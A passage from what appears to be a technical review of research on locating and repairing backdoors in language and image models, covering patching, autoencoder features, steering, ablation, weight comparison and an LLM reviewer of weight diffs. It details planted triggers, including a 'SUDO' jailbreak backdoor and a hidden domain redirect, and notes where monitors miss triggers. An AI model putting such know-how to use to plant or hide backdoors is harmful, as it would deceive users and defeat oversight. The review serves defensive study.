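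To find out what the late heads normally do, the researchers repeated the test without triggers, comparing prompts that began in French or German with prompts that began in English. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both tests (an intersection over union of 0.18 to 0.43), whereas chance would give almost none. Many of these heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers. These results are evidence that the backdoor works through the model's ordinary means of choosing a language, which is a problem for detectors that look for unusual components.

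### Following the French trigger through 32 layers

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail, using 100 prompts for most tests. The trigger is three words long, or nine tokens. When the researchers restored the residual stream at the last of these tokens, recovery of the preference for French rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0). Attention heads in layers 3 to 6 bring information there from the earlier tokens. None of the 128 heads in those layers recovered more than about 3% of the preference, and the best ten together recovered only 20% to 25%. So the usual summary, that about ten early heads compose the trigger, leaves most of this stage unexplained.

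These heads seem to build each word from its tokens and then combine the words mostly regardless of order. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 69.8% of the time in the sixth, which fully reversed the words. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across the words, the model's output still favoured French for only 12% of prompts.

No MLP between layers 8 and 30 added to the effect. The researchers trained probes to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and the probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. However, they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The trigger's effect was still present, since replacing the residual stream at the last token with its corrupted version, at any of the layers tested, almost completely stopped the switch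 to French.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak, because the usual direction is consistent from sentence to sentence only in layers 0 to 5. There is stronger evidence that a monitor that checks the middle layers for signs of French would miss this trigger. Monitoring for the trigger itself might still work, since Antoun and colleagues found features that respond to it over a wide range of depths in the same model.

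The replacement test is also less informative about layers than it seems. In the earliest layers, the stream at that position still mostly represents the trigger's last token, so corrupting it breaks the trigger. In the final layer, the model predicts its next token from that position, so corrupting it would disrupt nearly any behaviour. The test therefore identifies a token position that everything passes through, but it counts every layer at that position as causal.

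The last stage is the MLP in layer 31, which turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 63% of the effect, but this MLP isn't a good place to remove the backdoor because it also produces ordinary French. Restoring the attention in layer 17 recovered another 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off didn't reliably weaken the trigger. Corrupting the last position could make the output nonsensical, though the researchers did not measure the damage systematically.

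### Features that detect and features that control

A layer's output mixes many signals, and an investigator would like to remove only the backdoor's signal. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and tested features in two ways.

To find detectors, they recorded which features were active at the last token of the trigger, and compared this with ordinary training text and with requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests matter because a feature that only means "write French now" would also be active there. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

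$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An F1 of 1.0 means that the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never on the comparison texts.

To find features that control the behaviour, they selected up to ten candidates from each autoencoder. They set each candidate to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the share of French or German continuations fell. They also used each candidate to steer English prompts without triggers, at four strengths, and recorded the highest share of continuations that switched language. Each test used 100 prompts. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, from autoencoders whose training text contained the triggers in about 1% of examples.

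| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Detection was perfect at every location tested, but only the residual stream gave useful control over the model's output. One attention feature was active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts, so a benchmark that scored only detection would give it a perfect score. Yet steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating it along with the other candidates had no effect.

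The residual-stream results are less solid than they appear in the table, because each entry is the best of four autoencoders. For French, only one of the four gave good control in both directions, with a steering rate of 0.89 and a drop of 0.79. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, and ablation reduced the share of French continuations from 0.82 to 0.03. A second autoencoder, with a dictionary four times as large, gave a drop of 0.61 but a steering rate of only 0.04. The remaining two had the perfect F1 scores, but passing the activations through them stopped the model from switching to French, so there was no switching for ablation to remove.

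The best layer also depends on the autoencoder. In a separate series with one large autoencoder for each layer, French steering peaked at 0.54 in layer 22. Ablation worked in much of the early and middle residual stream, but not after layer 31, where the share of French continuations rose from 0.71 to 0.77. By then the last MLP has already added output that favors French to the stream, and removing a few features doesn't undo that.

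Ablation almost eliminated the switch to German, but steering never induced it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data. Another of their results counts against that explanation. They trained some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. A residual-stream feature from one of these steered English prompts into German 93% of the time, and another steered them into French 91% of the time. So a single direction can make the model write German, but the features they selected from the trigger-enriched autoencoders did not.

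This trigger-free condition also shows that successful steering proves little by itself. A feature that makes the model write French may be unrelated to the backdoor, since any bilingual model may have such a feature. The researchers could not use ablation to check whether the trigger worked through these features, because inserting the autoencoders had already reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. In layer 26, ablation in this condition did reduce switching, from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German, but the best French detector there had an F1 of only 0.17. The autoencoders were trained without triggered prompts, but the researchers still needed such prompts to score the features.

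The researchers could not extend the results to the 24B model because its autoencoders did not train reliably. They also tried Apertus, another open model family whose developers had planted a German trigger. That trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because the training data contained so few examples of it.

Antoun and colleagues expect that in other backdoors, too, some features will detect the trigger, some will pass its effect forward and some will reflect the chosen output. They don't expect the particular layers, positions or features to be the same. This is a sensible reading of their data, but it remains a prediction because they tested only two similar triggers in one model family.

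### Different triggers take different paths through image models

Image models allow a better comparison between attacks because a public collection contains many backdoored versions of the same network. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses 12-block networks from this collection. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each one as a token. It adds a class token, which gathers information from the others, and predicts the image's class from this token at the end.

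For each layer, the researchers calculated a "backdoor direction" in the same way as the difference-of-means probe, using the same images with and without the trigger. They then steered the model by adding this direction to clean images and subtracting it from triggered ones. They did this once for all tokens together and once for the class token alone.

With a fixed trigger, such as a patch in one place, steering all tokens produced the attacker's class from the earliest layers on, but steering only the class token had little effect until later layers. Triggers that subtly alter the whole image reached the class token earlier. For one of these, SSBA, steering the class token began to work at about layer 5 or 6. The researchers think this is because the network can detect traces of such a trigger separately in every square of the image, whereas it must detect a fixed patch at a particular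 position. They saw a similar contrast in two other transformer designs.

All-token steering could succeed in the first layers even if the backdoor were in later ones. Before the tokens have exchanged much information, adding the average effect of a fixed trigger is nearly the same as pasting the trigger onto the image, so the later layers respond as they would to the trigger itself. The sharp rise in the class token is better evidence of location because it shows where the network has gathered the trigger's effect.

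For a given attack, these curves looked similar across datasets and poisoning rates. With SSBA, the attack success rate from steering first rose at layer 6 on one dataset and layer 5 on the other two. A layer identified in one network may therefore also be relevant in similar networks with the same kind of trigger, which is more encouraging than the Gaperon results. A defender would still need to know which kind of trigger to expect.

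Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the direction from the weights. They chose one direction $\hat{r}$ per network and changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that it could no longer write along that direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

In the 33 networks where the attack had worked at least 90% of the time, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while average clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a trigger that blends a fixed picture into the whole image, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time in one network with 100 classes. The result is strong evidence that the direction matters, but it can't identify a causal layer because the edit affects every layer.

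Some of the damage also doesn't show in the average accuracy. For one network with 100 classes, the researchers' detailed results show recall falling from 90% to zero on what appears to be the attacker's target class, while overall accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.6%. If that is the target class, the edit stopped the backdoor by preventing the network from choosing it. The researchers raise the same possibility for steering in the later layers, where subtracting the direction may rule out the target class.

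### Damage from unnatural activations

An intervention can put the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of one normal activation, (1, 0), with the second number of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures in practice with average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and a trained form of patching. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate computations that the model doesn't normally use.

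In the Gaperon work, the apparent location depended partly on the choice of corruption. Kulumba and colleagues mostly replaced the trigger with random noise, which made the model produce repeated characters, scraps of code or other broken text in six of ten test cases. They repeated the main measurements using common English words instead. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, but at layer 3, patching recovered 1% with noise and 47% with words. The researchers conclude that the midpoint is at layers 4 and 5 regardless of the corruption, but the 47% recovery at layer 3 suggests a somewhat earlier midpoint when words are used.

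An intervention can also produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. When they trained a direction to change the model's choice between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through the easier-to-detect kinds of planted pathway. The two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from normal ones had a ROC-AUC below 0.5 on this task, which means the misleading interventions tended to produce activations that scored as closer to normal than those from genuine interventions.

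Their own check forces downstream neurons back into the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This identified the misleading successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the ROC-AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

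The problem seems rare in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one demanding grammar test, where Liu and Chen kept the trained direction away from the model's main signals. Backdoored models may be more prone to the problem, because a backdoor is a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary prompts. A strong steering vector could activate it by a different route from the trigger's.

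### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed parts of a language model that were helping it recall a fact, other parts compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect across model sizes and families, especially for attention heads in later layers, though the compensation was incomplete.

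*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for some of this. According to the paper, some components already push against the main ones in the intact model. Removing a main component also weakens the push against it, so the output changes less than researchers expect. Under either explanation, a small effect from ablation doesn't show that a component was unimportant.

Backup pathways may have compensated for ablation in the case of the French trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the researchers ablated the heads that the triggers share with ordinary language processing. For German, the model became clearly worse at predicting the continuation. For French, ablation made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models, although patching had identified those heads as important. The researchers suggest that extensive training on French gave the models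 redundant pathways, but they didn't test this by finding and removing the backups. The explanation also can't be checked against Gaperon's true circuit, which is unknown, whereas the circuit in a hand-built toy model is known.

### Knowing the trigger first

In every backdoor experiment in this section, the researchers already knew the trigger. They needed it to save triggered activations, make similar fake triggers and calculate backdoor directions. For this reason, Karayalçin and colleagues say that their method is not a defence. Someone who receives an unfamiliar model does not have the trigger and usually has no example of the planted behaviour.

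*Patcher* (2026) describes a method for finding the trigger in a single prompt that a user has reported as producing an unsafe answer. The method calculates how sensitive the probability of that answer is to each token in the prompt, then separates the most influential tokens from the rest by clustering. The trigger's length doesn't have to be known in advance. An investigator could use the recovered tokens to build the triggered and corrupted prompts that patching requires. With a trigger like Gaperon's, the order of the words would matter little, but the tokens within each word would have to be in the right order. The method can't be used until the backdoor has produced a response that someone notices and reports.

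## Evidence from attempts to repair the located layer

A natural way to test whether a particular layer or set of attention heads carries a backdoor is to repair the model there. If the location is right, the repair should stop the planted behaviour, restore normal answers on triggered prompts and preserve the model's other abilities. The same repair elsewhere should work less well. The attack success rate measures only whether the planted behaviour has stopped, and several repairs look much weaker once researchers check these other outcomes.

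### How Backdoor Attribution picks attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, located backdoors in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then repaired the models. They planted three backdoors in each by LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The label backdoor makes the model classify sports stories as world news when certain lines of verse surround the prompt. The fixed-output backdoor makes it reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" to any request that begins "Current year: 2024". The jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

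The researchers began by training a probe at each layer to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones at the last token. From layer 1 on, the probes were 90% to 100% accurate. They also tested each layer's probe on the other layers. From layer 3 on, a probe worked almost perfectly on neighbouring layers, and in the example they show, probes from layer 17 onwards were largely interchangeable. They take this to mean that the backdoor signal develops through the network and then settles into a final form. But as with the TrojAI probes, later layers may only be passing the signal along, and the probes may only be detecting the trigger's words.

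To find heads that cause the behaviour, they patched one head at a time. For head $j$ in layer $i$, they averaged its output at the last token over triggered prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_{ij}$. They then ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced the head's output with this average, and measured how much more probable the planted response $y'$ became. They call the difference the causal indirect effect (CIE):

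$$\text{CIE}_{ij}(x, y') = P(y' \mid x,\, a_{ij} = \bar{a}_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the response, so each term is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the replacement raises the probability of a two-token response from 0.01 to 0.09, the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the effect is 0.2. The researchers averaged the effect over many prompts and ranked the heads by that average. They used probabilities rather than the attack success rate because one pass through the model scores a whole response, whereas measuring the success rate requires generating the response token by token.

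Most heads had almost no effect. One head in layer 30 of Llama-2 raised the probability per token of the fixed refusal by about 20%, but the full refusal can still be very unlikely. If a sentence has ten tokens with an average probability of 0.2 each, the model will produce the whole sentence about once in ten million attempts. Even the top-ranked head may therefore be unable to set off the backdoor alone.

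### Removing the heads and subtracting their vector

The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. For the second, they added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to make a "backdoor vector":

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top 32}} \bar{a}_{ij}$$

They subtracted this vector from the residual stream at the last token of triggered prompts, one layer at a time. They also added it on clean prompts. The table gives the attack success rates, with each vector result taken from its best layer.

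| Model | Backdoor | No repair | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

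The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under a new title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. Its abstract still says that removing about 3% of heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. That is true of only two of the six cases, both on Llama-2. For the fixed-output backdoor on Qwen, removing 16 heads left the rate at 82.4%, and removing 32 worked slightly less well.

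The vector did better in most cases. Vectors built from random heads changed the attack success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, so the ranking identifies heads whose outputs are related to the backdoor.

The vector worked best in early layers (3 and 5) and middle layers (16 and 17), and had almost no effect after layer 27. Yu and colleagues conclude that it represents features from early to middle layers. Yet for the fixed-output backdoor, one of the strongest heads is in layer 30, so subtracting the vector at a middle layer removed that head's average output long before the head had computed anything. The best layer for subtraction shows where the rest of the network is most sensitive to the vector, but the heads that produce the signal may be in other layers.

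The scoring rules can also misclassify responses. The fixed-output attack counts as successful only if the response contains the exact sentence, so a refusal with different wording counts as a successful repair. The jailbreak attack counts as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so meaningless text would also count. The paper does not report how either repair affects answers to clean prompts.

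### When one refusal replaces another

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the fixed-output experiments on both models, using the original code and also testing on prompts not used in the fine-tuning. On these prompts, removing 32 heads left the attack success rate at 65.2% on Llama-2 and 74.2% on Qwen, so both repairs looked at least as good as before. The researcher then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort every response into one of four groups: good, strange (a suitable answer with irrelevant additions or small errors), wrong, or refused.

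On Llama-2, removing attention heads stopped the backdoor only about 1% of the time when all refusals were counted. The success rate had seemed to be about 30%, but in 58 of 256 responses the model had only changed the wording of its refusal, for example to "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". On Qwen, removing heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

Removing heads also made Qwen's answers to clean prompts worse, from two heads onwards, and it began to refuse harmless requests. The attack success rate started to fall only at four heads. On Llama-2, removing fewer than 32 heads had no effect on the backdoor, and removing 32 also made clean answers worse. If the heads served only the backdoor, removing them should not have harmed clean answers.

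To score the vector, the replicator defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR). Write $G_{\text{after}}$ for the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ for the share that the model gives when there is no trigger:

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

The BASR is 0 for a perfect repair and 1 for a model that never answers triggered prompts well. On Llama-2, 30.47% of answers were good after the repair, against an expected 65.63%, which gives a BASR of 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. It was 100% before the repair, so the vector removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% when measured by the ordinary attack success rate. On Qwen, the BASR fell from 99.5% to 72.0% (1 − 20.70/73.83), so the vector removed about 28% of the effect, compared with 75% by the ordinary measure.

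The new score also changed which layer was best. On Llama-2, the ordinary rate was lowest when the replicator subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the responses there were the sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." The share of good answers was highest at layer 11, about ten times the share at layer 20, so the 46% comes from layer 11. An investigator who relied on the ordinary rate would have chosen layer 20, where only about 3% of answers can have been good and the repair's success would be about 5%.

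The replication covers only one type of backdoor, and that type is especially prone to this error because a chat model can refuse in many ways. The label backdoor has only four possible answers, so exact matching is less misleading there. With 256 prompts, the 30% figure for good answers has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is too small to explain a gap this large. The judge was a language model, but it agreed with the replicator on 256 of the 280 responses both labelled. The replicator reviewed the other 24 and attributed 13 to the judge's mistakes and 11 to human mistakes.

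A more serious limit is that the BASR stays high both when the backdoor is still active and when the vector has removed the backdoor but damaged the model's ability to answer. These failures are equally bad for a user, but the difference matters for localisation because damage would suggest that the vector affects the right mechanism along with much else.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, does measure whether normal answers return. It uses gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for every neuron, searching for a small set whose removal restores normal responses to triggered prompts. In its main example, a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, removing 0.42% of neurons stopped the attack and restored the quality of answers to triggered prompts to about the original model's level, as measured by word overlap with reference answers.

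*SafeSeek* shows that a low attack success rate does not always mean that a model has been repaired. When the researchers left out one part of the optimisation method, the attack success rate again fell to 0%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72% to zero. The model had collapsed and could no longer produce the planted refusal or anything else useful.

They also ran the search over whole attention heads instead of neurons. Removing 3.6% of heads reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, and the model answered triggered prompts better than it did after the neuron-level repair. An investigator could therefore describe the backdoor's location in at least two ways, each supported by a fairly successful repair.

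### Repairs that also work in other places

Doubts about using repair as evidence of location go back to work on ordinary facts. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, could complete correctly. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted prompt has random noise added to the subject's name. A layer's tracing score is the share of the correct answer's lost probability that returns when the researchers restore the MLP outputs around that layer.

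They then tried to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. For this they used ROME, a method that edits one matrix in one MLP. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer towards 1:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the new answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

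If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best for facts with a high tracing score at the edited layer. The correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers therefore also tried other editing methods and goals, where success varied more. One goal was to erase a fact without replacing it, which is the closest to removing a backdoor. Across all these tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

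Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at other layers. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where an edit would best change it. They tested two fairly small models on short English prompts about facts, and nobody has repeated the comparison for backdoors, either fact by fact or trigger by trigger.

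In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the effect of making the best possible edit at a location instead of a convenient one. They started from an earlier study that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the original steering vectors, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there.

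Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train an edit for each set of heads. These edits often worked as well on random heads as on the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit to all the heads. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to all the heads, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

This weakens the random-head comparison in *Backdoor Attribution*, where the random vectors were sums of average outputs, much like the original steering vectors in the truthfulness study. The random vectors' failure shows that the chosen heads' outputs are related to the backdoor, but a trained edit at other heads might have suppressed it just as well.

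A successful repair is weaker evidence of a backdoor's location when the edit has more freedom. A trained edit can add a new behaviour that overrides the old one from almost anywhere in the network. Setting a head's output to zero adds no new behaviour, so if this ablation alone restored normal answers, it would be much better evidence that the backdoor depended on that head. The replication did not find this result on Llama-2.

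Work on making language models forget parts of their training data has run into the same problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of that field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the located ones. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) includes this control, comparing each located set of components with a random set of the same size.

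Researchers also cannot verify one localisation method's answer by scoring it against another's. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that this shows only whether the two methods agree. Both could still be wrong.

Some repairs don't need a precise location. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger. In *SafeSeek*, fine-tuning the whole model removed the backdoor about as well as fine-tuning only the located parts, roughly 1% of the parameters. The located repair took less compute, but its success would be evidence for the location only if fine-tuning a random 1% of the parameters worked less well.

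### Inputs that still work after the repair

A repair can stop the known trigger and still leave much of the backdoor behind. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. A trigger moves the network's internal features into a region that the network assigns to the attacker's class. The researchers argue that training on poisoned images creates a region that many inputs besides the one the attacker chose can reach.

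In tests of two standard repairs on CIFAR-10 networks, the original triggers succeeded between 7% and 21% of the time after repair, where chance is 10%. Other inputs that did not look like the original triggers still produced the attacker's class 63% to 87% of the time. Retraining the network on triggered images with their correct labels often had the same weakness, even though a defender who can do this already knows the trigger.

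An edit may therefore break the connection between the trigger and the region without affecting the region itself. An investigator who then tested only the original trigger would conclude that the edited layer carried the backdoor, when that layer may have been only one of several routes into the region.

Adversarial examples work on clean networks too, so some of these inputs may succeed for reasons unrelated to the poisoned training. To reduce this risk, the researchers looked for inputs that move the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger. But they defined the region to include everything the network assigns to the attacker's class, including genuine members of that class. They also chose the inputs separately for each image, so the results don't show that one new trigger would work on many images.

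In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors. They generated these words with simple rules for splitting text by syllables or characters, so some may have been close to the original trigger. Their repair first searches for words that act like triggers, then looks for neurons to prune.

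## Evidence from comparing and swapping weights

An attacker's changes stay in the weights whether or not anyone uses the trigger. An investigator who has a clean version of the same model can therefore compare the two sets of weights to look for altered layers. But training on clean data also alters layers, so the investigator has to separate the changes that matter to the backdoor from those that don't.

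### Swapping layers between two copies

One way to separate them is to undo the changes one layer at a time. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a network on clean data and then trained a copy of it further on poisoned data. They compared the two copies in three steps:

1. Replace one layer of the backdoored copy with the same layer from the clean copy, and measure the attack success rate. Repeat this for every layer.
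2. Rank the layers by how far the rate fell.
3. Insert backdoored layers into the clean copy in that order, until its attack success rate reaches a chosen share of the backdoored copy's rate (95% by default).

The drop that determines the ranking is

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored, layer } \ell \text{ restored}}$$

Suppose the backdoored copy has a success rate of 98%, which falls to 20% with a clean layer 5 and to 90% with a clean layer 3. The method then puts the backdoored layer 5 into the clean copy, because replacing it caused the larger drop. If that raises the clean copy's success rate only to 70%, the method adds the backdoored layer 3. If the two together reach 95%, they are the "backdoor-critical" layers. Putting clean layers into the backdoored copy tests whether the backdoor needs the layers they replace, and putting backdoored layers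 into the clean copy tests whether they are enough to produce the backdoor.

In a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, the only critical layer was the weight matrix of the first fully connected layer. Restoring any other layer left the backdoor working, and inserting this matrix alone gave the clean copy the backdoor. But the dimensions Zhuang and colleagues give imply that this matrix holds about 98% of the network's weights, so swapping it replaces almost the whole network.

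Their results on larger networks are better evidence that a few layers can carry a backdoor. They count each array of weights or biases in ResNet18 as a layer, for a total of 62. With a fixed pattern as the trigger, between 4 and 10 of these were critical. At the lowest learning rate, the number rose from 7 to 10 during training, while at the highest it stayed at 4 or 5. The number of critical layers for the same trigger can therefore depend on the attacker's training settings.

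The type of trigger mattered more. About 9% of layers were critical for a fixed pattern, 7% for a photo filter, and 41% for a trigger that another network generates. The last layer's weights were critical for all three patterns tested, but not for the filter. The last layer was also not critical in the language models BERT and DistilBERT. In these models, the critical layers made up about half of all the weight arrays and included attention matrices near the output and linear layers in various blocks. Different starting weights mostly led to the same critical layers in ResNet18, so the result is fairly repeatable for one network and trigger, but those layers are a poor guide to which ones are critical for another network or trigger.

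Layer swapping is the most direct test of whether an altered layer helps cause the backdoor behaviour. However, the researchers needed triggered inputs to measure the backdoor's success rate, and a clean copy of the model that differed only in lacking the poisoned training. A buyer might have the public model that a supplier started from, but copying one of its layers into the supplied model would also undo the legitimate fine-tuning in that layer. As with ablation, restoring a single layer may have no effect if other altered layers can produce the behaviour without it.

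### Ordinary training changes weights everywhere

Simple subtraction needs neither the trigger nor any input:

$$\Delta W_\ell = W_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_\ell^{\text{base}}$$

The size of this difference is weak evidence of a backdoor, because training on clean examples changes the weights too. If 90% of the examples are clean, most of the change in a layer may come from learning the ordinary task.

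The difference in weights can be large even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units, and adds a vector $a$ to the residual stream when the first is active and $b$ when the second is. Its output matrix has the columns $(a, b)$. Exchanging the two units, along with their input weights, doesn't change what the MLP computes. But the columns become $(b, a)$, and subtracting the original matrix gives $(b-a,\ a-b)$, so the comparison marks the layer as altered.

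Researchers therefore examine what the change would make the layer write. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple parts and sorts them by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $u_i$ is the extra direction that the changed layer writes into the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. Real differences have hundreds of parts, but if fine-tuning had only made hidden unit 3 increase the probability of the word "whale", there would be one part, with $v_1$ picking out unit 3 and $u_1$ pointing towards "whale".

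Researchers translate a direction $u_i$ into words by multiplying it by $E$, the matrix the model uses to convert its final residual stream into a score for each token. The product $Eu_i$ shows which tokens the direction favours. The sign of $u_i$ is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged. A high score therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the layer affects a token, but not whether it made the token more likely.

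### Bulut's one-page summary

Bulut used these scores to look for backdoors in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model with 18 blocks, after fine-tuning it to write code for web requests. The main backdoor makes the code contact billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test when the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial".

A script takes the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with the most changed MLP neurons. It scores each direction against all 262,144 tokens and converts the scores to standard deviations from their mean. The first table on the page lists the 40 tokens that stand out most, favoring tokens that clean fine-tuning rarely affects.

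In Bulut's example, the first token on the list is "invalid". It is among the ten best-scoring tokens for 20 directions in blocks 11 to 17, and its highest score is 7.8 standard deviations. It is not a candidate for the table in any of 30 clean fine-tunes.

"Invalid" is part of the planted output, so blocks 11 to 17 at best help write that output. The page can't show where the model recognises the trigger. It also leaves out most of the change. In three models Bulut examined during development, the 16 directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix in a typical block. Earlier blocks could contain changes that the backdoor needs but that don't point clearly to any word. Bulut did not restore blocks 11 to 17 to their original weights to see whether the redirect stopped, so the example shows that these layers were altered but not that they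 cause the redirect.

The second table covers the last block's MLP in full. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six sample tasks and feeds each one's embedding to this MLP, once with the old weights and once with the new. For each token, it lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. In the example, "invalid" is at the top of the row for "test", which is not the case in any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

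The rise in "invalid" scores 9.9 compared with the clean fine-tunes, which is within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean models on the same scale. The backdoor stands out because of which word rises and where. An investigator who looked only for the largest change could easily have picked a harmless one.

### What the reviewer caught and missed

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read each page along with a brief stating what the supplier was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. Six of the seven pages it missed did list "invalid", mostly in just one or two rows.

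Bulut checked whether the reviewer was using this evidence. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged one model when the brief allowed the redirect to ".invalid", and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain. These are good controls on the reviewer, but removing a row from the page doesn't test whether the model's behaviour depends on the blocks named in that row.

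The method did much less well on some other backdoors:

| Backdoor | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
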